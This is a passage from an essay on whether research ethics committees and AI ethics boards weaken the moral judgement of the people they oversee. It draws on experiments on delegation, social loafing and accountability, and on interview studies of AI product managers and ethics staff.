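Researchers also face problems that are not anticipated on any form. Pollock describes a researcher who is interviewing someone at home when the person's spouse joins in. The spouse may stay for a minute or the whole hour. Once it becomes a joint interview, the rules require the spouse's written consent, so the researcher must either interrupt the conversation with paperwork or judge from the spouse's willing participation that they agree.

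Dementia research can raise harder problems. In *Considerations for legal, ethical, and effective practice in dementia research*, David, Del Giovane and colleagues (2024) drew on their own experience to invent a set of cases. In one, a 78-year-old man with Alzheimer's disease is having a brain scan for a committee-approved study. He lacks the legal capacity to consent, but he is keen to take part and his wife has advised that he would want to. After fifteen minutes he presses the alarm and tells the researchers he doesn't know what he is supposed to be doing. The law in England and Wales requires them to stop if he objects. David and colleagues think he is probably confused rather than objecting, so they advise the team to remind him why he is there and continue only if this calms him, taking care not to talk him into it. They offer a checklist for such moments, which is also a form, but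 one that researchers fill in while they are dealing with the problem.

These cases show that approval in advance leaves a lot undecided, but not that it makes researchers worse at deciding. A researcher with no committee would have met the same spouse and heard the same alarm. Pollock goes further and argues that rigid procedure is "deskilling" because it discourages discussion and undercuts researchers' own judgement. But in most of Pollock's examples, the researcher can see a sensible course of action and the rules stand in the way, which is disempowerment rather than deskilling. A disempowered researcher needs more discretion, whereas a deskilled one needs practice before getting more discretion. Disempowerment might lead to deskilling if researchers stop looking for answers they aren't allowed to act on, though Pollock has no evidence on how often this happens.

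Pollock still accepts that research needs outside review, and asks that it be proportionate to the risk. Pollock reports that the literature contains no recorded case of harm or complaint from qualitative health research, which is based on interviews and observation. Committees reviewed much of that research, which may partly explain the lack of recorded harm or complaints.

### Giving responsibility back to researchers

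Dyck and Allen (2013) go further in *Is mandatory research ethics reviewing ethical?*, arguing that responsibility for ethical conduct should be transferred to researchers. Dyck is a psychologist at Griffith University in Australia, and Allen works in its research office. They judge review boards by the standards that the boards apply to research, and find that the boards don't respect researchers or each other, lack merit and integrity, and are neither just nor beneficent. They argue that compulsory review has few benefits and places a much larger, mostly hidden burden on society. They allow a possible exception where participants are so vulnerable that someone else may need to watch over their well-being.

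The *Journal of Medical Ethics* published Dyck and Allen's paper and replies to it. Hunter (2012), in *How not to argue against mandatory ethics review*, identifies several arguments against review, including that it harms researchers' ethics, has little evidence in its favour and delays valuable work. He considers these arguments weak at best and thinks they partly conflict. Dunn (2012), in *Getting the justification for research ethics review right*, objects that Dyck and Allen mistake what justifies review, so their list of its harms misses the point.

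It is fair to ask for proof that committees protect participants, but people who claim that committees corrupt researchers should have to prove that too.

The exception for vulnerable people causes more trouble than it seems to. It would surely cover the men at Tuskegee, who were mostly poor farmers whom doctors had lied to about their illness. But if the researcher decides who counts as vulnerable, she is again the judge in her own case. The exception would also cover the hypothetical chatbot for teenagers discussed earlier, and any other product for children or people who are ill.

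Calling for responsibility to be transferred back to researchers also assumes that they no longer have it. *Clinical governance and research ethics as barriers to UK low-risk population-based health* takes a more moderate position. It holds that responsibility for sound studies lies with researchers, "where it has always been", and that committees can reduce the risk of unethical research but cannot prevent it. This fits the previous section's conclusion that adding a reviewer does not reduce anyone else's duties. It also means that someone can insist on researchers' responsibility without wanting to close any committees.

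### The parallel dispute in hospitals

Hospitals have another kind of ethics committee, which helps doctors and families make decisions about a patient's care. These committees began with a 1976 court case in New Jersey. The parents of Karen Quinlan, a young woman in a coma, wanted doctors to remove her ventilator. The court ruled that the doctors would be immune from legal liability if a hospital ethics committee agreed that she had no reasonable possibility of recovering awareness. The committee's agreement would not relieve them of their duty to care for her properly.

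*Society's Choices* (National Academies, 1995) reports that participants at a 1977 conference generally agreed that committees with members from several disciplines could usefully advise doctors and families facing hard choices about treatment. Critics feared that the committees would do more than advise. The physician Mark Siegler made this criticism in the subtitle of his 1986 article, *Ethics Committees: Decisions by Bureaucracy*.

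Later interviews with doctors suggest that the charge persisted, but also that doctors want different things from a committee. *The Meaning Given to Bioethics as a Source of Support by Physicians* reports on doctors who look after children on long-term ventilation. They commonly valued an ethics service for helping them think through a decision rather than for making it. One had never found a consultation much help, because "committees don't take a stand". In *Living bioethics, clinical ethics committees and children's consent to heart surgery*, one interviewee compares going to the committee with jumping through a flaming hoop, and says it felt worse to be told at the end to make up your own mind. Yet people worried about responsibility shift would want a committee to hand the decision back.

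Doctors interviewed in *Physicians' Acceptance of Triage Guidelines in the Context of the COVID-19 Pandemic* had to decide which patients to admit to intensive care, and asked a senior doctor at another hospital for a second opinion. They wanted to be fair to patients and to keep the responsibility from falling on one person. Both opinions went on record, and nothing in the doctors' accounts suggests that they took less care because they shared responsibility. Wanting to share it is therefore not in itself a sign that someone has stopped thinking, though we can't tell from interviews like these whether anyone's judgement got better or worse.

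### What defenders of committees propose

Daniel Sokol, a lawyer and bioethicist who has sat on several research ethics committees, defends them against the psychologist Steven Pinker, who wanted bioethics to "get out of the way" of medical research. Sokol thinks enthusiasm leads researchers to underestimate risks, and that letting them assess their own studies would be like letting the police judge the police. Nearly all researchers would sincerely consider their own work exemplary. A committee can often reduce a risk with little effort, for example by asking the team to test a device once more in the laboratory before attaching it to a person.

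Sokol admits that some bioethicists suffer from "ethical hypochondria" and that he has seen committee members question researchers with venom. A reader replied that Sokol never addresses Pinker's central claim, that the benefits of faster research outweigh the mostly minor harms that committees worry about. Sokol also does not refute Johnsson's argument, because a researcher's judgement may fade after twenty years of leaving ethical decisions to outsiders, even if an outsider may well judge a given study better.

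Dawson and colleagues take the worry about judgement more seriously. They would keep review before a study and add a second review after it, which one of them, Chesmal Siriwardhana, had proposed in 2015 as a "post-research ethics audit". Researchers could then compare the harms and benefits they predicted with what happened, and discuss problems nobody foresaw with committee members and participants. The second review would also show whether committees regularly overestimate risks or researchers regularly overestimate benefits. Dawson and colleagues prefer this to monitoring a study while it runs, because monitoring tends to be reduced to annual reports and many committees lack the capacity for more. They would review riskier studies more thoroughly, and are thinking mainly of research in wars and disasters, where plans change quickly.

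These reviews look promising as practice in moral reasoning, since people learn more from a judgement when they find out how it turned out, but they are weaker as a check on misconduct. Dawson and colleagues want researchers to review their own projects first, so the people with the most to hide would write the first account. They want the review to be about learning, not punishment, but accept that serious violations must have consequences, and researchers who know this may keep quiet. They say only that the reviews may help, and ask for research into whether they work.

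*Rethinking ethical reflexivity and oversight in health research through an ecosystem approach* (Wright, Ali and colleagues, 2025) reports on a workshop of 19 ethicists held in Cape Town in December 2022. Wright and colleagues think people expect too much of committees. By the time a plan reaches one, a funder has chosen which diseases to study and an institution has decided how much time its researchers get to think. Afterwards, the researchers face dilemmas that the committee never sees. Wright and colleagues therefore want funders, institutions, journals and researchers to accept ethical responsibilities of their own. A funder can make ethical reflection a condition of a grant, as Stanford University has done with proposals for AI research. Committees would remain independent and could still challenge researchers, but would also mentor them.

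This would give researchers some of the practice that Johnsson and colleagues fear they are losing, but it carries two risks. First, Wright and colleagues make everyone involved responsible for ethical conduct, which invites the diffusion of responsibility that critics of boards complain about unless each party has a definite job. They name some jobs, such as the funder's choice of studies, but don't settle who must answer when a study goes wrong. Second, a mentor may find it hard to reject a plan she helped write.

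### The missing comparison

Critics and defenders base almost all their claims about how review affects researchers' judgement on argument, personal experience or interviews. None of these writers cites a study comparing the judgement of researchers who work under review with that of similar researchers who don't. A search of PubMed, the main index of medical papers, found none either, though one may exist in another field.

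Such a study could be run. Shore got ethics approval in Finland in less than fifteen minutes, because an early check found that interviews with university staff posed no risk, and he reports similarly light systems in Switzerland and Austria. Researchers could give anthropologists in those countries and in Britain the same unfamiliar case, such as the spouse who joins the interview, and have judges score the answers without knowing which country they came from. The countries differ in other ways, including how they train anthropologists, so it would be better to test the same people before and after a change in the rules. Until someone runs such a study, the claim that committees deskill researchers is a reasonable hypothesis supported by a good deal of testimony.

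### How product teams differ

We could not apply even a good study of researchers directly to people who build products. *Reconsidering ‘ethics’ and ‘quality’ in healthcare research* describes a common academic objection to review, that standard procedures reduce researchers' autonomy to choose their own questions and methods. An engineer at a chatbot company seldom has that freedom. Her manager decides what she builds and when it ships, so a board with real power takes that power mainly from the manager. The engineer might gain influence if the board asks to hear from her.

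Academics can also appeal to the standards of their discipline. A former university leader in Austria told Shore that his country trusts academics to follow their disciplinary codes. Product teams include people from several professions, some of whom may never have had to justify their work on ethical grounds. These people have less skill to lose, so the worry about deskilling applies more to a company that already has experienced safety staff and then moves their decisions to a board.

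A company that sets up a voluntary board can ignore its advice or close it, whereas a researcher who needs a committee's approval cannot dismiss the committee. The damage that Shore describes is more likely under a board that can block a release, because staff have little reason to learn the phrases a weak board favours. Under a weak board, the team may not bother to prepare for review at all. Companies also publish less. Beecher found his examples partly because researchers had described their experiments in journals, but a company can keep its test results private.

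Finally, Pollock's case for light review depends on the risk being low, and a chatbot that talks to teenagers about food is not low-risk. A product team may also change the chatbot's model every few weeks after approval, and usually only the company's own rules require the team to go back to the board. Researchers who want to change an approved study usually have to go back to the committee, which can take months.

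## Experiments on delegation, second checkers and accountability

Nobody seems to have run an experiment on an AI ethics board. Psychologists and economists have studied simpler situations that resemble parts of one, in which people hand a decision to somebody else, share the job of checking, work under an imposed minimum, or expect to have to explain their decisions. Most of the participants were students doing an unfamiliar task for about an hour, with little money at stake. Unlike interviews, these experiments can separate cause from coincidence. A product manager who tells an interviewer that someone else handles ethics might say the same at a company with no board. But the experiments are a poor guide to the size of any effect among engineers who have worked together for years on a product that can put someone in hospital.

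### Letting someone else make the selfish choice

In the "dictator game", one player decides how much of a sum of money to share with another, who has no say. *Self-Interest through Delegation* (Hamman, Loewenstein and Weber, 2010) reports three experiments on a repeated version of the game. Some players shared the money themselves, while others hired agents to do it. Recipients got significantly less when agents decided, and in many cases close to nothing.

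The players who hired agents didn't have to choose a mean split themselves, because an agent who wants to be hired again has a reason to choose one for them. A company that picks its own ethics board could do something similar, much as banks once shopped around for credit ratings. If it replaces difficult members until the board is lenient, it may release a product that no executive would have approved alone. The comparison doesn't hold for a board whose members the company can't replace and who gain nothing from a release.

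Bartling and Fischbacher (2012), in *Shifting the Blame*, studied who gets punished for a delegated decision. They put students in Zurich into groups of four. Player A could divide 20 points equally, or keep nine, give nine to player B and leave one each for the other two. A could also delegate the choice to B, who then had to make it. One of the two players who stood to lose could then give up a point to take away up to seven points from the others, split however that player chose. Each point was worth three Swiss francs, about $2.40 at the time. The study had 920 participants across seven versions of the game, with 144 in the main version. In one version, A could delegate to a die instead of to B.

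| How the unfair split came about | Average points taken from A | Average points taken from B |
|---|---|---|
| A chose it (main version) | 4.27 | 0.75 |
| A delegated and B chose it (main version) | 1.31 | 3.96 |
| A chose it (die version) | 4.64 | 0.35 |
| A delegated and the die chose it (die version) | 2.98 | 0.68 |

Delegating to B spared A about 70% of the punishment for the same outcome. Delegating to a die also reduced A's punishment somewhat. Avoiding punishment was a major reason for delegating. Only 17% of A players delegated when nobody could punish them, compared with 56% when somebody could. In a ten-round version, the punishers never became harsher towards A players who delegated, and the share of decisions delegated rose from 53% in the first five rounds to 66% in the last five.

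The experiment's design partly explains why A was punished less when B was punished more, so the result is weaker evidence than it looks that blame is a fixed quantity. Punishers had only seven punishment points to spread over everybody, and the reported averages imply that those who punished A for choosing the unfair split used nearly all of them. They couldn't punish B heavily for a delegated choice without punishing A less. A may also have deserved more punishment than A got, having passed up the chance to divide the points fairly.

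Delegation does not always shift blame away from the decision-maker. In Garofalo and Rott's *Shifting blame?*, one player always made the decision, but a spokesperson sometimes announced it. When there was room for shifting blame, recipients punished both people more often and more heavily for an unfair split if the spokesperson announced it than if the decision-maker did. So an executive who makes a decision and has the board defend it could be punished more than one who defends it herself.

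In the Zurich game B made the decision, like a board with binding powers. Bartling and Fischbacher suspect that advice can shift blame too, though they didn't test this. They mention management consultants, and quote a restructuring firm which advertised that a temporary executive could make unpopular decisions and leave the permanent leadership "untainted by any residual negative feelings". They measured how harshly other people judged A, not how carefully A thought. The result gives a company a motive to set up a board it can point to later, but we can infer little from it about whether the company's engineers would run fewer tests.

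### Sharing a checking job

People often put less effort into a task when they share it than when they do it alone. Psychologists call this social loafing, and it is a form of the diffusion of responsibility that critics of ethics review boards worry about.

*Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation* (Cymek, Jahn and Manzey, 2016) reports an experiment in which 36 people, all but one of them students, ran a simulated chemical plant for 48 minutes. One of their three jobs was to check an automated system's diagnoses against the raw readings. Some participants worked alone. Others believed that a partner at the next workstation was checking the same diagnoses and that only the team's joint result would count. Those working alone fully checked about 112 of the 144 diagnoses, and those with a partner about 85. The gap widened over time, as those working alone checked slightly more and those with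 a partner slightly less.

Each pair in Cymek and colleagues' experiment checked about 125 different diagnoses between them, which was not significantly more than the 112 that one person checked. They concluded that loafing can eliminate the benefit of a second checker. The results don't establish this, because the pairs did better on average, and with only 36 people a real improvement of that size could easily fail to reach significance. The automation also never made a mistake, so the experiment could only count checks and could not measure whether a second person helps catch errors.

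In *Redundant Automation Monitoring*, Cymek (2018) reports two experiments in which the automation did fail. People who shared the monitoring with a partner, and expected only the team's result to count, found 25% fewer failures than people working alone. This time the pairs' combined performance was no better than one person's. People in another group, who also had partners but expected individual feedback on their performance, monitored about as well as people working alone, and their pairs did better than one person. Having a second checker therefore made people careless only when they expected nobody to look at their own work.

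In both experiments, partners worked side by side, whereas a board usually reads a file after the team has finished. *Lean back or lean in?* describes a 2022 experiment by Cymek and Manzey in which two people checked chemical products one after the other. The second checkers saw that the first made almost no mistakes. Over time they checked less often, and they missed more defects than people checking alone. If this carries over to ethics review, a board may read a team's files less carefully after a series of good ones.

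*Lean back or lean in?* (2023) reports a test with a robot as the first checker. The final sample was 42 students, who searched 320 pictures of circuit boards for scratches, cracks and bad soldering. One group received the pictures with marks from a robot, which had only pretended to inspect the boards. The marks were perfect for the first three-quarters of the session, then omitted five defects. This group found an average of 3.3 of those five defects, compared with 4.2 for students working alone.

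The students who followed the robot still uncovered almost all of each picture and took their time over it, but they seem to have looked without paying full attention. Records showing how long board members spent on a file, or that they opened every page, would not rule out the same inattention. The board in the invented chatbot case might have read page nine and still missed the problem.

The combined result was less discouraging. Of the 24 defects in the last quarter, the robot marked 19 and the students found an average of 3.3 more, or about 22 in total. A student working alone, finding 4.2 of every five defects, would have found about 20. Measuring only the students' attention would have made the robot look harmful, because they were less attentive with its help, but together they probably found more defects than a student would have found alone.

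People who loaf don't always say they feel less motivated or responsible. In the 2016 experiment, participants with partners agreed much less that they were solely responsible for the monitoring, which was true, but they did not differ significantly from the others in how motivated or liable they said they felt. The British Psychological Society notes a similar finding in the circuit-board experiment, whose participants felt responsible for the search even though those helped by the robot searched less attentively. An engineer could honestly tell an interviewer that she still feels responsible for teenagers' safety, yet test less than she would without a board.

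Earlier research on social loafing suggests that people loaf more when nobody can tell who did what, when the task seems unimportant, when a partner is good at it, and when their own work duplicates someone else's. A chatbot team that sends a joint report to a board of experts meets at least the first and third conditions. It avoids the last if the board looks for different things, as a child psychologist would from an engineer testing software.

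Evidence from workplaces is thinner. Human Reliability (2024), a consultancy, summarises a 2020 review by Koyama and colleagues of double-checking in hospitals, where a second person often confirms a drug dose. The review found insufficient evidence that double-checking led to fewer errors or less harm than a single check, which does not show that it fails. The consultancy stresses that the checks need to be independent, because a nurse who hears the first nurse's answer tends to confirm it. A board faces the same risk if it begins with the team's own conclusion that the chatbot is safe.

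Laboratory experiments may understate the problem because participants know that somebody is watching. In Robohub's *Do humans get lazier when robots help with tasks?*, Cymek said the effect needs testing in real workplaces with skilled workers. The researchers expect a larger loss of motivation in long, routine shifts with little feedback. But the experiments may also overstate the problem, since students have no professional pride in circuit boards, while some engineers care a great deal about what they build. Several of the experiments agree, but the same Berlin group produced most of these results, so an independent replication would be more useful than another experiment by that group.

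### How much a team can relax before a board does harm

Whether loafing matters depends on how much the second checker catches. Suppose a team working without a board catches a share *p* of the problems in its product, and a board would catch a share *q* of those the team misses. If *p* = 0.8 and *q* = 0.5, the team misses 20 of every 100 problems, the board catches ten of them, and the other ten reach the public.

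If the team knows that the board will look, it may relax. Say that its catch rate falls to *r*. The share of problems that both miss is then (1 − *r*)(1 − *q*), and the board reduces the total only if this is smaller than 1 − *p*, the share that the team used to miss alone. Rearranging gives the condition for the board to help:

*r* > 1 − (1 − *p*)/(1 − *q*)

For this team the break-even rate is 1 − 0.2/0.5, or 0.6.

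| | Team misses, per 100 | Both miss, per 100 |
|---|---|---|
| No board, team catches 0.8 | 20 | 20 |
| Board, team still catches 0.8 | 20 | 10 |
| Board, team relaxes to 0.7 | 30 | 15 |
| Board, team relaxes to 0.6 | 40 | 20 |
| Board, team relaxes to 0.5 | 50 | 25 |

A board that catches half of what reaches it can therefore make up for at most a doubling of the team's misses. That leaves a sloppy team a lot of room to slip, but a team that catches 95% doubles its misses by slipping to 90%. A weaker board leaves less room. If *q* is only 0.2, a team that used to catch 80% makes the overall result worse once it falls below 75%. If the board catches 80% of whatever that team leaves, the result can't be worse than before, even if the team stops checking altogether.

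The 2016 experiment gives a rough idea of how much less people check when they have a partner. People working alone checked 78% of the diagnoses, and people with partners checked 59%. If each partner had checked at random, the break-even rate would have been about 47%, so the pairs should have done better than people working alone, and on average they did.

These results depend on *q*, the share of the problems missed by the team that the board catches. This may be much lower than the share of all problems that the board would catch on its own. If failures are independent, as the usual case for redundancy assumes, two parts that each fail one time in ten will both fail only one time in a hundred. But a team and a board that read the same file, trust the same tests or come from similar backgrounds will tend to miss the same things. Suppose the board would find half of all problems on its own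 but only one in ten of those that this team misses. Then 18 problems in 100 get through instead of ten, and the break-even rate rises from 60% to about 78%. If the board misses everything that the team misses, it adds nothing, and any relaxation by the team does harm.

Relaxing also changes which problems the team misses, because a busy team may first stop catching easy ones, which a board would spot at once. Suppose the same team always missed 20 hard problems in 100, and the board finds two of them. If the team relaxes and catches only 60% of all problems, it misses another 20 easy ones. The board must catch more than 18 of those for the total number of missed problems to fall below 20. So a board that is excellent at spotting obvious problems can still do harm if the team would have found most of them anyway.

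Partners missing the same failures may also explain why Cymek's pairs did no better than one person in 2018. If two partners each find 25% fewer failures than they would alone, but miss different ones, together they should still find more than one person working alone, unless that person catches about 89% or more. So either partners tended to miss the same failures, people working alone were very good at the task, or there was too little data to see the difference.

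Adding more reviewers doesn't always help. Cheng (2005), in *Redundancy and Reliability*, uses a mathematical model to show that more redundancy can make a system less reliable, because people free-ride on each other. Cymek and colleagues cite calculations by the political scientist Scott Sagan, which show that, assuming each extra person makes everyone about 15% less reliable, crews of two or three do better than a single operator, but larger crews eventually do worse.

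The calculation treats all problems as equally serious, although they differ. If a team lets through ten spelling mistakes but the board catches one dangerous piece of advice about fasting, the product is safer overall. The calculation also leaves out the downsides of false alarms. But it does show that the responsibility-shift argument depends on how much teams relax. Critics have to show that teams relax by more than the board makes up for, and none of the experiments above comes close to showing this for a company.

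### When control feels like distrust

A board might also reduce effort by imposing a standard. In *The Hidden Costs of Control*, Kosfeld and Falk (2006) paired each "agent" with a "principal". The agent's effort was the number of points they chose to give up, and the principal received double that number. Before the agent chose, the principal could set a minimum or leave the agent free.

Most of the agents did less when a minimum was set, even though a minimum only rules out low effort and so would never lead purely selfish agents to do less. Those who reacted badly said they saw the minimum as a sign of distrust. A low minimum could reduce the principals' earnings, because they lost more from the reduced goodwill than they gained from the selfish agents. A higher one made up most of the loss by forcing agents to do more.

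Later experiments have partly supported the finding. *The Hidden Costs of Control*, an entry in FORRT's register of replications, lists one follow-up, by Ziegelmeyer and colleagues in 2012, and records the outcome as mixed. They repeated the experiment four times and largely confirmed that the hidden costs exist, but usually found them too small to outweigh the gains from control. Other economists have reproduced the effect in variants of the game. In one, it disappeared when the minimum applied to both parties. In another, agents resented control by a member of their own group about as much as control by an outsider.

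These games are the nearest thing to a laboratory test of the complaint by Johnsson and colleagues that institutionalised distrust damages the people it controls, and they support a modest version of it. If a board requires 200 test conversations, a team that would have run 500 may treat that as enough and run only 200. The last two variants suggest that the company might avoid some of this effect by putting its executives under the same rules as its engineers, and that an internal committee would not avoid resentment just by being internal. But the agents in these games were deciding how generous to be to the person who controlled them. A team tests a chatbot for the sake of teenagers, who did not impose the rules, and it may care about them even if it resents the board.

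The agents also didn't lose any skill. They knew exactly what more effort would do and chose to put in less. If people behave this way under a board, the cause is lost goodwill, not moral deskilling, and better relations might restore that goodwill quickly.

### Expecting to explain oneself

A board can also make people more careful, because they know someone will question them. In 1999 the psychologists Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock reviewed the experiments on this in *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* and found that the effects vary with the circumstances. Accountability is most likely to produce careful, self-critical thought when people learn, before forming an opinion, that they will have to justify themselves to an audience whose views they don't know. It also helps if the audience is well informed, wants accuracy, cares more about how they reached the judgement than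 about the result, and has a legitimate reason to ask.

The easiest way to satisfy people whose opinion you know is to agree with them. When you can't tell what they think, you have to prepare for objections from several directions, and you may find a good one. For Shore's colleagues who learned which phrases their ethics committee liked, the audience had become predictable. A company's board could become predictable too. The chatbot team has no idea what the psychologist will ask about its first submission, but by the sixth it may have a paragraph ready for her.

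The timing of accountability matters because people defend positions they have already taken. In an experiment that Tetlock published in 1983, participants read the evidence in a murder case and judged whether the defendant was guilty. They normally gave too much weight to whatever they read first. Knowing beforehand that they would have to justify their verdict prevented this mistake, but learning it only after reading the evidence did not, because it couldn't undo how badly they had already taken the evidence in.

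Many company reviews come too late by this standard. If the board first sees the chatbot two weeks before launch, the team has already spent months on it and the marketing department has booked the advertisements. The team's members will probably think hard about how to defend the product. The board might get better thinking from them by asking in the first month how they plan to find out whether the chatbot is safe for a girl who isn't eating.

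People who expect to be judged only by results tend to stick with a failing course in the hope that it will come right, while people who expect to explain their reasoning are more willing to drop it. This difference between accountability for process and for outcomes is less intuitive, since the public cares about outcomes. A head of product who must explain in writing why she went ahead after a bad test has more reason to stop and look at it than one who will be in trouble only if the launch fails.

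Thinking more doesn't always improve people's judgment, either. Lerner and Tetlock describe experiments in which accountable people took more notice of irrelevant information, presumably because they didn't want to look as if they had missed something. An anxious team could likewise send the board 300 pages in which the one finding that matters is easy to miss.

So a board may make a team relax because someone else is checking its work, but it may also make the team think because it has an audience. Of the experiments described here, Cymek's from 2018 comes closest to combining these two effects. In that experiment, expecting individual feedback cancelled the effect of having a partner. But feedback on how many failures someone spotted is simpler than having to defend a judgement, and the participants got it only once, at the end of a short session. No one has yet tested how engineers would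 respond to their twentieth review, when they know the questions and nothing has gone wrong.

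## What company staff say about who is responsible for ethics

Unlike students in a laboratory study, who can leave after an hour, people who build AI products have managers, launch dates and careers to think about. Researchers have interviewed and surveyed a fair number of them, mostly about the ethics teams, guidelines and launch reviews inside their own companies. None of these studies is about a board of outsiders, so they offer only indirect evidence about external review, but they show whom staff consider responsible when several groups share the work. Two large companies have also moved ethical decisions back to product teams, which is close to the remedy that critics of review propose.

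### Trusting that someone else has checked

Product managers coordinate a software team's work and get its products ready to ship. *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers* (Smith, Luka and colleagues, 2026) reports on 25 interviews with product managers in the United States and an online survey of 303 people in product-related jobs, mostly in the US, Britain and Canada. Google funded the work, which appeared at a conference on fairness and accountability in June 2026.

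Some of the interviewees, usually at larger and more specialised companies, had done nothing about the responsible use of generative AI because they assumed other teams were handling it. One of them, whom the researchers call Peter, hadn't seen anyone check the product. He said that a product passes through so many teams and so much bureaucracy that he was "just trusting my colleagues have already approved this". Critics of review boards fear this kind of reliance on other people's approval.

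But those people were his fellow employees, and nobody had asked him to rely on them. An ethics board might give him better reason to trust, because he could find out what it had read and concluded. It might also make him trust more. The interviews aren't enough to settle this, because Smith and colleagues don't report how many of the 25 talked like Peter, and didn't compare companies with many reviewers to companies with few. They suspect that their volunteers were already more interested in responsible AI than most. If so, Peter's attitude is probably more common among product managers in general than among the volunteers.

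When Smith and colleagues asked about the challenges of using generative AI responsibly, 76.57% of respondents ticked "lack of clarity on what 'responsibility' looks like". These people didn't know what they were supposed to do, which is different from not knowing whose job it was. Only 17.16% ticked a lack of clarity about expectations or relevance to their own role, which is closer to Peter's problem. However, 27.39% ticked "none", which adds up to more than 100% with the 76.57%, so either at least a dozen people ticked both or one of the numbers is wrong.

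The survey is better evidence about people who use AI at work than about people who build it. Respondents qualified if they used generative AI in their everyday work, which could include drafting emails with a chatbot. About half said product manager best described their job, and nearly a quarter worked in product marketing. Only a fifth worked in information technology, while 28% worked in manufacturing or retail.

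### What goes with doing more

About 80% of respondents reported at least one responsible practice. The most common was protecting data privacy, at 46.9%. Only 25.4% had audited a generative AI tool, and 14.2% had done adversarial testing, in which people try to make a system misbehave.

People who reported committed leaders, written principles or a company policy on generative AI were more likely to report each of the eight practices in the survey. Smith and colleagues say that such conditions make some practices up to fourteen times more likely. The claim is based on an odds ratio of 14.44 for adversarial testing at companies with a policy. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so multiplying the odds by 14 does not multiply the chance by 14. This table shows the difference, using invented starting shares.

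| Condition and practice | Odds ratio | Share without the condition (invented) | Share with it | Times as likely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy and adversarial testing | 14.44 | 5% | 43% | 8.6 |
| Principles and ethics training | 7.06 | 20% | 64% | 3.2 |
| Principles and data privacy | 1.83 | 40% | 55% | 1.4 |

These differences are still large, but they don't necessarily mean that a policy makes anyone more careful. Smith and colleagues point out that a company might publish its principles and start an ethics course in the same month. Conscientious employees may also be more likely to know that their company has principles, while careless colleagues at the same company say it has none. Respondents described both their company and their own conduct, and nobody checked either account.

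Staff at companies with more ethics rules and more attention to ethics from senior management report doing more about ethics themselves. This is weak evidence against the worry that such measures make staff leave ethics to others. It is even weaker evidence against that worry about boards, because board members offer to do some of the work that a manager would have to do herself under a policy.

People whose companies offered clear incentives were more likely to report most practices, but the link was not statistically significant for data privacy or for documenting models openly. A manager can read a supplier's terms of service on her own initiative, but she needs money and permission to assemble a team of testers.

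Engineers and ethics specialists in earlier studies described product managers as gatekeepers who decide whether a product goes ahead. The product managers saw themselves more as guardrails, keeping to standards that executives had set. Smith and colleagues ask where the chain of responsibility ends if engineers look to product managers and product managers look to executives. They argue that companies should worry less about which person is responsible and more about building collective responsibility.

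That seems the wrong lesson to draw from Peter, whose company already has plenty of collective responsibility. Another interviewee, Michael, described a tool that would have helped Peter more, because he could have used it to check whether anyone had approved the product. Product managers at Michael's company use the tool to log every request for data, the data's licence and how it was collected. The approval number then goes on the product's record, where security, compliance and accounting staff can look it up. Smith and colleagues reach a similar conclusion, and warn that giving responsibility to product teams without clear roles and matching incentives will probably reproduce the confusion.

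### Responsible for one's own part

Many developers held management responsible for unethical code well before generative AI. *The Reasonable Developer*, a set of slides by the software engineer Verbeek-Mast, quotes a 2018 survey by Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers. In the survey, 79.6% of respondents agreed that developers have an obligation to consider the ethical implications of their code. But when asked who is ultimately most responsible for unethical code, 57.5% chose upper management and only 19.7% chose the developer who wrote it. Both answers can be right, because developers can have a duty to take care without being the ones who must answer for the result.

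*Ethically Aligned Design of Autonomous Systems* (2019) describes other developers who were committed to preventing harm but in the end left the main responsibility with their users. One who worked on AI for healthcare, however, felt directly responsible for the well-being of some users.

For *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain*, Widder and Nafus (2022) interviewed 27 people who work on AI at companies, universities and open-source projects. Nearly all acknowledged that AI could do harm, and nearly all thought that dealing with it was the job of someone else, usually outside their own team.

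Widder and Nafus trace this to modularity, the practice of building software from self-contained parts so that nobody needs to understand how every part works. One researcher who had developed a general method for making models more accurate could see nothing worrying about it. Another participant compared himself to the maker of a pipe-making machine whose customer had used the pipe for gun barrels. An engineer who built demonstrations of machine translation expected the next engineer to know about bias, and thought the client who deployed the service was responsible. A technical lead at a company that made virtual-reality software for defence clients was relieved that programme managers dealt with the customers. This let him "turn a blind eye to certain social aspects", and the company was changing its processes to keep him out of customer conversations altogether.

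The technical lead resembles J, MacIntyre's train scheduler, who learned as a young man that the cargo was not his business. But J could have found out what the trains carried by looking in a wagon, and the technical lead would have more difficulty learning what his work involves. Widder and Nafus explain in their summary for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute that modular work breaks up the knowledge a person needs to think about ethics. Someone who builds one component may not know what data went into the previous one or who will use the next, and finds it harder to feel responsible as a result.

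All of this arose without an ethics board. A board could make the problem worse if engineers came to see ethics as another component that someone else supplies. It could also help by requiring one person to explain how the whole product works and who will use it, which no engineer in the study had to do.

Later work deals mostly with the same problem between companies. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025) describes supply chains in which so many firms share control, and so few keep good records, that each can plausibly blame another, creating a "nobody's fault" environment. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (November 2026) still relies on Widder and Nafus for the point that people take responsibility only for components they control. Nguyen and colleagues find that responsibility is also diluted within a single organisation when several teams or levels of management share it.

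### Ethics staff who can only persuade

Many large technology companies employ people to work full-time on ethics, in departments with names like Responsible AI or Trust and Safety. For *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023) interviewed 25 people, 21 of whom worked or had worked on responsible AI, mostly at very large companies. They found that these specialists had very little power, which suggests that the companies had not really transferred their ethical decisions to them.

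The ethics staff seldom had the authority to insist on a review or the money to fix a bad dataset, so they relied on persuasion. One of them, Kate, rarely used the words "fairness" or "ethics" and told product teams she was there to help them make a better product. Most teams were friendly, but managers were under pressure to launch, and nobody senior gained anything by holding up a colleague's product. Frequent reorganisations, which gave one intern three bosses in three months, also broke up the relationships the ethics staff depended on.

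Some product teams regarded ethics as "somebody else's problem" and tried to give all the work to the ethics staff. This was a poor arrangement because the ethics staff lacked the product teams' authority and understanding of the model. It is also the clearest example of a responsibility shift in these interviews, though the evidence comes mainly from ethics staff describing colleagues they found difficult.

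Siva, a director who oversaw a good deal of automation, was one of the few interviewees from outside responsible AI. He bristled at the suggestion that he might consult the company's fairness team, saying that each team had its own standards and that the company reviewed its launches. Academics had publicly criticised his part of the business several times for racial bias in its algorithms, but he said he had never noticed an ethical problem near or after a launch and attributed this to the company being "well-managed".

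Siva had not left ethics to anyone else. He is only one example, but critics of ethics review seldom discuss managers like him, who willingly take responsibility for their decisions and see nothing wrong with them.

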